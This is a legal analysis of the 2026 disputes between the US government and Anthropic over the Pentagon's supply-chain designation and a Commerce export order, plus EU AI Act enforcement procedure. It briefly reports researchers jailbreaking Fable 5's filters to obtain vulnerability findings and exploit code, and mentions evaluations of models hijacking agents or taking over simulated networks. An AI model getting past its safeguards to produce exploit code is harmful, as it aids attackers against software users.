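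The Pentagon had trusted Anthropic until the dispute. It vetted the company for 18 months before granting its Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no recorded supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2, 2026. The incidents were also less serious than they first sounded. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation its executive had asked about.

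Officials kept working with Anthropic after calling it an unacceptable threat. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. Claude was to stay in use for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with the concern that it might sabotage a military operation.

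The government can explain the six months by saying that a system troops already use is hard to replace. It can also say that it kept negotiating because a signed contract would have solved the problem. But in one court filing, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If that was the real concern, a signed contract would not have removed it.

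### What each court made of the evidence

The government's explanation of the risk changed during the California case. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the danger of future updates. By the summer, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings are hidden.

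In Judge Lin's view, that left only the claim that officials could not trust Anthropic. She found no evidence that the company would turn to sabotage and no explanation of why the Pentagon's own tests would miss a problem. She also noted that Michael had written his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. She found that the designation was arbitrary under the *State Farm* test and that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

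The D.C. Circuit read FASCSA as requiring only that Anthropic might train Claude not to do things the Pentagon wanted, so the Pentagon did not need evidence of secret sabotage. Anthropic can hardly deny that possibility, because it publicly defends such limits. The two courts disagreed about the evidence partly because they were applying different statutes.

But the courts also gave different weight to the same uncertainty. Judge Lin thought the Pentagon could protect itself by testing new models and refusing any it disliked. The majority let the Secretary decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Judge Lin's view is more convincing for the version already installed, which Anthropic could not alter. The majority has a better argument about later versions, because tests miss some problems and refusing every update would eventually leave troops with an outdated model.

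### Less intrusive measures

Both statutes let the Secretary exclude a supplier only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so.

Judge Lin found that Hegseth had repeated the required phrase without considering any alternatives. Section 3252 also required him to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered and why they would not work, but the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any. The government later argued that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of work done by subcontractors. Lin replied that the memorandum never mentioned subcontractors and that ordinary procurement rules already appeared to cover them.

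The National Law Review reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted the Secretary's preference for a "clean break" over checking each use of Claude system by system, which would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. Anthropic objected that the designation had branded it a national security threat. The majority thought ending its contracts for the same stated reasons would have hurt its reputation just as much, and noted reports that investors had since valued the company at more than $900 billion. But a rising valuation doesn't show that the designation did no damage. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars of business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

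The statutes have nearly the same requirements on this point, so they explain little of the courts' disagreement. Judge Lin wanted proof that Hegseth had considered alternatives before he acted. The majority appears to have been satisfied that there was a sensible reason to reject them. Lin's approach fits better with the *Chenery* rule, under which courts judge an agency's action only by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

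### Skipped steps and harmless error

Pentagon rules under Section 3252 require a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote the Anthropic assessment instead. He said a reorganisation had given his office that job for AI, but the Pentagon had not shown that it had changed the rule. The missing assessment mattered because it would have come from an official who was not in a contract dispute with Anthropic.

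FASCSA normally requires officials to warn a supplier and consider its reply before excluding it. They can postpone both steps if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and Hegseth declared that one did. Anthropic says he bypassed these protections.

The government argued in California that any mistakes were harmless because nothing would have changed Hegseth's mind. Judge Lin disagreed, reasoning that a reply from Anthropic could have corrected the memorandum's basic mistake about what the company could do to an installed model. Hegseth's determination to act on what he knew, in her view, did not show that he would have ignored better information.

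The D.C. Circuit majority excused the procedural shortfalls in its case because an earlier process "would not have affected the [Secretary's] decision", according to Anthropic's later petition, as quoted by The Vanguard USA. That conclusion depends partly on how the majority read the statute. If trained restrictions are enough to create a supply-chain risk, a technical explanation of who can access an installed model would make little difference. Anthropic had also been arguing with officials for months about the two uses it would not allow.

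Even so, the majority's reasoning fits poorly with *Hesai*, in which the same court had refused five weeks earlier to assume that a company's reply would have been useless. The reasoning is also troubling because it makes it easier for an official who has already firmly made up his mind to claim that hearing the other side would have been pointless.

### Due process

Both courts also considered whether the Constitution entitled Anthropic to a hearing before the government acted. Judge Lin found that it did, because Anthropic, like Hesai, met the stigma-plus test by losing its eligibility for government work. She also found that the government had shown no emergency that justified acting without warning, because the Pentagon controlled when it would install any new model.

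The D.C. Circuit majority held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough, given the Pentagon's legitimate need to act quickly. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic told the court on June 4 that it had received the Pentagon's decision on that request. Later that month, the court combined Anthropic's second petition with its first.

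The government can distinguish *Hesai* on two grounds. FASCSA expressly allows urgent action, and Claude was already in military systems during an armed conflict, whereas the Hesai listing did not involve removing anything from a battlefield. These are reasonable arguments for moving fast, but they do not fully explain why officials who had been emailing Anthropic's chief executive for three months could not have sent him a draft of the memorandum and asked for a reply within a few days.

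### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for what it says. To prove retaliation in the Ninth Circuit, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

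Suppose an agency drops a software supplier a week after its founder criticises the agency on television. The timing helps the founder's case, but the agency would still win if its files showed that it had decided before the criticism to drop the supplier because the software kept crashing.

Judge Lin found that Anthropic had proved all three parts. Amodei had spoken publicly about how the government should use AI, the measures threatened to cripple his company, and Hegseth had attacked its "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. The memorandum also listed the company's behaviour in the press as a reason the risk had grown. The government argued that it would have acted anyway because Anthropic refused the contract terms. Lin rejected that argument because officials had worked under the same limits for two years and had never called the company a supply-chain risk in private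 negotiations.

The government also asked for the more lenient *Pickering* test, which courts use when the state acts as an employer or a customer. Under this test, courts weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations well. Judge Lin held that the test did not apply because the government had gone far beyond choosing its own suppliers, and that the government would have lost under it too.

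The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public statements about AI safety, and it kept seeking a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused to accept "all lawful uses".

Both courts relied on the continued negotiations. The majority saw them as evidence that officials bore no grudge, but Judge Lin thought they showed the government seeking a deal in private while punishing Anthropic in public. Differences between the statutes can't explain this disagreement, because both courts were applying the First Amendment.

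The scope of the cases partly explains the difference between the two rulings. In California, Anthropic was also challenging the President's order and the ban on all business with military contractors. A dispute over military use of Claude does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using it, or why a contractor could not use it for unrelated private work, so those measures look more like punishment. Keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain is closer to an ordinary purchasing choice, which gave the majority an easier explanation for the designation. But Hegseth's post was also before the majority, because Anthropic had challenged it as part of the FASCSA decision.

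### A dangerous model or an unreliable supplier

The Pentagon's finding concerned whether Anthropic would supply a product that did what the military wanted, and neither case depended on a model evaluation that found Claude unusually dangerous. A finding that a model is very good at breaking into networks is a different kind of claim and needs different evidence, since test scores cannot settle whether a company is trustworthy and a company's good reputation is weak evidence of what its model can do.

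A finding about a model's capabilities would also fit these statutes poorly. UK AISI found that two OpenAI models could take over a simulated company network, but this does not show that someone might tamper with the copies an American agency uses. Nor would a finding that a model could help someone make a virus. An agency worried about such dangers would need a different legal power, and neither statute would let it stop sales to the public.

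Findings about security weaknesses fit section 3252 much better, because it refers to what an adversary may do to a system and does not say that the adversary must be the supplier. If tests showed that foreign spies could easily hijack a model used in a weapons system, the Pentagon could argue that an adversary might subvert it, even if the developer was loyal. CAISI's finding that attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models is evidence of this type. FASCSA would cover such findings even more easily, because "any person" includes a criminal hacker. Neither court had to decide this.

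Judge Lin's decision does not bind other courts, though they may find it persuasive. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive authority over FASCSA petitions, so its reading will govern every developer excluded under that law unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. An administration that wants to exclude a supplier over its usage limits now has a strong reason to choose FASCSA over Section 3252.

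Judge Lin's constitutional rulings carry over more easily to other statutes. Even if a test had found a real danger in its model, a developer could use them if officials imposed a penalty much broader than the danger warranted, or publicly tied the penalty to the company's opinions. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would help the government most when a supplier has openly refused to let its model do something, and less when the government finds that a company might behave badly in a way it has never suggested.

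### The request for rehearing

On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, with either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that Hegseth skipped FASCSA's protections, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own due process decisions, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026).

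The government filed its opposition to rehearing on November 18. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports its argument that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance for the full court to settle. That argument is hard to accept for the meaning of "manipulate", because the majority's reading could cover many technology suppliers. The government's better argument is that the two courts were interpreting different statutes, so their results do not conflict. But this does not resolve the apparent tension with *Hesai*, and rehearing exists to settle that kind of disagreement within one court. When the government filed its opposition, no ruling on the petition had been reported and the FASCSA designation remained in force.

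In the California case, the government appealed Judge Lin's preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government would have to appeal her August decision separately, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the Washington case, updated on November 16, does not mention such an appeal. If the government does appeal, the Ninth Circuit could uphold the August decision without disagreeing with Katsas about FASCSA, but it would have to decide for itself whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for speaking.

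## The June 2026 export order and informal requests to AI companies

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation in two courts, but when the Commerce Department restricted the company's newest models in June 2026, Anthropic complied, publicly disputed the evidence and negotiated. One of its customers sued instead. The customer had to rely on an export statute that bars most of the claims people can bring against other agencies.

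### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went to the public with filters meant to block dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On the evening of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

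The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. TNW (2026) reported that UK AISI lost access while it was still evaluating them.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but did not explain how, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers who found a way past Fable 5's filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

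The government says it made a request before issuing the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out Sacks's account beside Anthropic's. An unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems.

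Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new frontier releases. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

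Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they show only how much this one jailbreak revealed. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Officials could therefore have worried more about what a better jailbreak might release than about what the Amazon researchers found, though they would have needed some evidence that such a jailbreak was likely.

On June 26 Lutnick eased the order, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more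 harmless coding requests.

Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The original order had covered only two models, so the government ended the negotiations with more influence over Anthropic's later releases than it had at the start.

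### How a letter can require a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually publishes rules that apply to every exporter, but it can also send one company a private "is informed" letter that immediately requires a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

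According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

The military intelligence power is a weak basis for a worldwide ban. It could support a licence requirement for a customer with links to Chinese intelligence, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner, including people with no such links. The government could answer that a spy can open an account from any country under a false name, so a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern, but found no precedent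 for using these grounds against every foreigner.

In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans questioned the use of the emerging-technology power and asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for identifying such technologies. Commerce could argue that "interim" controls exist for cases that can't wait for that process.

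Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that this kind of letter didn't require one. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported. But Transformer had reported that CAISI's evaluation had little influence on the decision, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". In an ordinary APA case, the government would have had to produce the record, which a judge could have used to determine which account was right.

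### Whether using a model is an export

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to correct some code. The model runs on a server in Virginia. She receives only the corrected code, not the weights, so she cannot run the model herself or pass it on.

BIS has long treated this kind of remote use of software as a service, not an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies still rely on. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power. The bill is only modest evidence of that, because a later House cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018.

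For a foreigner inside the United States, Commerce has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to that person as an export to their home country. The rule probably covers a French engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights, but probably not a French student in Boston who types questions into Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release.

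Commerce's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's human-readable source code from the version that computers run. That is also possible with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version.

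Another theory is that some of the model's answers are exports. The rules cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this could include answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. This theory would support a licence requirement for working attack code much better than one for every conversation, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves, including for harmless uses such as writing a cover letter.

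Anthropic could also have cited an exception for software that is already widely available. That argument would have been awkward because the company's best case was that customers never receive the software.

Under the ordinary meaning of the rules, Anthropic had the better argument about most customers, and the government had the better one about employees who handle model weights. But a court might never have decided the question on that basis, because Congress has restricted judicial review of export controls.

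### What the review bar leaves

50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts Commerce's functions under the export statute from most of the APA, including the duty to invite public comment on new rules and the whole chapter on judicial review. An earlier export law had a similar exemption, and ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under that law as "final and unreviewable".

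This would have made Anthropic's strongest factual argument much less useful. If eight other models could produce the same exploit, a judge applying the *State Farm* test would ask why Commerce had restricted only Anthropic's, but a company cannot bring that claim under § 4821. The bar also weakens arguments based on *Loper Bright*. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) describes how that decision leaves agencies open to legal challenge when they depend on broad terms such as "national security". But the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on a section of the APA that § 4821 excludes.

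A company can still claim that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that courts developed this claim before the APA existed and use it for agencies that Congress has exempted from the Act, such as the Postal Service. The company must generally show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear, mandatory prohibition, which is much harder than showing that it misread its statute. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said such claims rarely succeed, comparing them to a "Hail Mary pass" in football.

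A 2022 case suggests how hard it is to challenge export controls in court. FedEx argued that the Commerce Department could not hold it strictly liable for helping customers violate export controls, that is, penalize it even for shipments it did not know were illegal. The court considered the claim but rejected it, citing the statute's text, its own precedents and deference on national security (Justia, *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, 2022). Trade Law Daily (2022) reported that the judges said they would struggle to find that the law "plainly forecloses" Commerce's reading.

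In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (D.C. Circuit, 2022), a Chinese textile company disputed the Commerce Department's finding that it used forced labour and argued that the department had no power to restrict exports to it on that ground. The appeals court upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend the restriction, as MLex's *US appeals court rejects injunction in Changji Esquel Textile case* (2022) reports.

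An *ultra vires* challenge to the Anthropic letter would have faced the same problem. A judge might well have thought that a chatbot's reply is not an export, but still found nothing in the statute that clearly forbids Commerce from treating it as one. A claim that Commerce skipped a mandatory step would have been more promising, if the House members were right about the required process and the "interim" label did not excuse Commerce from following it.

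Constitutional claims also survive, because § 4821 excludes only the APA and courts expect Congress to be very clear if it wants to bar such claims. Anthropic could have argued that due process entitled it to see and answer the unclassified evidence before Commerce shut down its product. The government would have replied that it had asked the company to act and that foreign spies could already have been using Fable 5.

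Anthropic could also have alleged retaliation. Hegseth celebrated the export order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. His comments are some evidence of hostility, but he did not sign the letter, and Amazon's report gave Commerce a reason to act that was unrelated to Anthropic's opinions.

A company that ignored the letter would get a hearing before Commerce could impose a civil penalty, since § 4821 makes an exception for that procedure. Few developers would risk ignoring it, because violating export controls can also be a crime.

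### Legion's lawsuit

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a California legal software company, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It had used Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its software developers were Canadians working in Canada. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors could get ahead while it waited. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. In a report carried by Business Standard, its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg he feared the government could do the same to a company such as OpenAI.

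MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion alleged the order exceeded the export statute, the emergency powers law IEEPA and the APA. The government would have answered the APA claim with § 4821. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which IEEPA protects from control. To win that argument, Legion would have had to explain why a limit in IEEPA applied to an order Lutnick issued under a different law.

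Legion had a good argument for standing, even though the order was addressed to Anthropic. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and the order barred Anthropic from serving Legion's Canadian developers without a licence. The government could have argued that Legion's American employees lost access because of how Anthropic chose to comply. But Anthropic had no practical way to block only foreigners, and it had said it wanted to restore access as soon as possible, so cancelling the order would probably have fixed that injury too.

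*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. Lutnick's withdrawal of the order had removed Legion's reason to sue, and no court appears to have ruled on any of these issues before the case ended. If Legion had continued, the government would have argued that there was nothing left to decide. Legion could have replied that Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, and that a defendant can't normally end a case just by stopping what it was doing. The order's quick withdrawal left undecided whether controlling remote access to a model is legal.

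### The request to OpenAI

On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the Anthropic order, OpenAI announced the limited release of GPT-5.6 that the White House had requested. Mayer Brown quotes the developer, without naming it, as calling the limited release a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability" within weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

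OpenAI could not have challenged the request under the APA, because a request that a company may lawfully refuse is not final agency action. But officials sometimes use a polite request to threaten a company, and the First Amendment can forbid such threats even if the officials never issue an order.

The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that in a private meeting she offered to be lenient with the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit continue. It held that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten government action to punish or suppress its speech. Because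 the case was at an early stage, the Court assumed the NRA's allegations were true. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at what the official said and how, whether the official had power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. OpenAI would have some good evidence of coercion, because Commerce had restricted a competitor's models two weeks earlier, after that competitor reportedly refused a request. OpenAI would have had reason to think that refusing could bring it a similar letter, even if nobody said so.

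When Kessler testified, Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers bypassed the process in Executive Order 14409, and that companies were now aware of this. His answer came weeks after OpenAI had agreed to the limited release, so it is better evidence about later requests than about the GPT-5.6 request.

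OpenAI would find it harder to show that the government wanted to suppress speech. Under *Vullo*, officials can still threaten to enforce a valid law against dangerous conduct. If the White House was worried that GPT-5.6 could help people break into computer networks, its request resembled a safety measure. No appeals court has settled whether a model's outputs are speech. OpenAI would have a much stronger case if an official had said that the model could launch once its outputs stopped criticising the President, and then mentioned export licences.

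On the public evidence, a *Vullo* claim over GPT-5.6 would probably fail. OpenAI could still argue that the government was using export powers to impose a pre-release review that no statute authorises, but that argument concerns statutory power and would face the same difficulties as an *ultra vires* claim.

### The unpublished review framework

The White House says that on August 1 it finalised its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. In August, Protect Democracy, a group that challenges what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. On September 1 it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices under the Freedom of Information Act.

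*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out Protect Democracy's argument that officials are now choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The government calls participation voluntary, and publishing the framework would help outsiders judge whether that is true. Protect Democracy also asked for a preliminary injunction, with supporting statements from several people, including Legion's Rothrock. CBS News reported that the framework was still secret nine days later.

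A suit for records under the Freedom of Information Act avoids many of the obstacles that developers face. The requester doesn't need to show that the framework has changed anyone's legal rights. The agency must justify withholding a document, and the judge decides afresh whether it may. Even § 4821 leaves this route open, because its list of excluded provisions omits the section containing the Act.

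The government can still withhold properly classified material, companies' confidential business information and some internal advice. The export statute also protects information such as licence applications. If Protect Democracy wins, it will get documents, but the win will not get a model released for a developer or its customers. The documents could help a later lawsuit, particularly if they show that officials planned to punish companies that declined to take part.

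### Quick cooperation or reviewable decisions

The government has good reasons to deal with some problems privately. Suppose a researcher shows officials that a popular model will help anyone attack hospital software. Publishing an explanation could teach criminals the technique before the developer has fixed the problem. If officials call the developer instead, it might add a new filter within a day, without hearings or a worldwide shutdown. Requests can also be less harmful than orders. OpenAI could still give GPT-5.6 to some customers, while Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers.

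Developers too may prefer private talks, which let them share commercial secrets more freely and avoid a public finding that their product is dangerous. Anthropic got both models back in 18 days but waited more than five months for Judge Lin's final ruling on the Pentagon designation.

Critics object that when the government pressures companies privately, nobody can check whether it was right. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has vulnerabilities, and asks whether the government can now shut off an American model whenever someone reports one. Developers also have a strong reason not to sue if they depend on officials' goodwill for their next release.

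Decisions made in private also make favouritism harder to detect. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, but it also develops its own models. Its report may have been sincere, and its researchers did find a way past the filters, but other developers still need to know whether the government would treat a similar complaint about them the same way. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

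Secrecy is easiest to defend for the details of a jailbreak, at least until the developer has fixed it. Publishing the legal authority behind a review, the standards officials apply or the name of the person who decides would not help an attacker, so secrecy about those is much harder to defend. The government could also release a fuller explanation of an emergency order once the danger has passed.

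Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. In the meantime, businesses that rely on frontier models have to plan for sudden withdrawals. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* advises them to set contract terms for what happens if the government makes a model unavailable, including how quickly the provider must move them to another one.

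## Challenging a risk finding in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, an express power to take a dangerous frontier model off the market, which Congress has not given any American agency. The Commission can also test general-purpose models, demand changes to them and fine their providers, the companies that put them on the market. A developer in Europe will therefore rarely be able to argue that no law covers such a measure, and will usually have to challenge the Commission's evidence or procedure. The UK government tests many of the same models but has no comparable power to restrict them.

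### From the training threshold to a fine

The procedure starts with the presumption that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. For a standard model, developers can estimate the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 2.7 × 10^25, which is above it.

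According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that the model's "specific characteristics" make it an exception. For example, it might show that it wasted much of the training and that the model performs far below the leading ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results, the number of users and access to tools.

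A dispute about TikTok suggests that the presumption in Article 52 is hard to rebut. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, presumes that platforms above certain sizes are "gatekeepers" with special duties. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that it was a challenger to the established platforms, but the EU's General Court rejected its case in July 2024, and ByteDance appealed. The Digital Markets Act requires arguments that "manifestly" call its presumption into question. Article 52 omits that word, so an AI developer may have a slightly easier task.

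A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. The deadline for challenging the original designation in court comes much sooner, so a provider that waits for the reassessment will miss it.

Article 90 of the AI Act lets a scientific panel alert the Commission's AI Office if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it.

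Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for documents and other information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) can give its testers deep access, including to the model's weights and to everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the tests, which keeps the provider from learning the questions but also makes testing mistakes harder to spot.

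Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, 2024). The AI Office may hold talks with the provider first. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Commerce ended its dispute with Anthropic in June in a similar way, but the EU process requires a formal decision.

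Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the European Commission's *Article 101* page lists failure to comply with one among the grounds for a fine. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

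| Step | Articles | Can the provider sue over it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model crosses the threshold | 51, 52 | No, because the Commission has not decided anything |
| The Commission rejects a rebuttal or designates a model | 52 | Yes |
| The scientific panel sends an alert | 90 | No |
| The Commission requests information | 91 | Yes if the provider must answer, which is disputed for the first requests |
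| The Commission demands access to the model | 92 | Yes |
| The Commission completes an evaluation | 92 | Probably not |
| The Commission requests changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Almost certainly, because refusal can lead to a fine |
| The Commission makes a provider's promises binding | 93 | Yes, although the provider offered them |
| The Commission sends preliminary findings | 101 | No |
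| The Commission imposes a fine | 101 | Yes, and the court can also change the amount |

No court has yet ruled on most of these steps, so the table relies on how EU courts treat similar steps in competition law. In 1981 the Court of Justice refused to hear IBM's challenge to the Commission's formal statement of objections, because the company could still answer it and challenge the final decision. In 2016, however, the court cancelled a Commission decision ordering the cement maker HeidelbergCement to answer a long questionnaire. The Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely for the company to tell why the questions were necessary.

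### A hearing before the decision

Under the Commission's procedural rules, a provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers. American courts have suggested similar access for lawyers with security clearances in cases about secret evidence.

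Those rules do not cover a request to withdraw a model, which could cost a developer far more than a fine. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, the Act applies rules from a 2019 regulation on product inspections to such measures. Officials must state the exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible. A developer could also rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right to see their file, subject to confidentiality.

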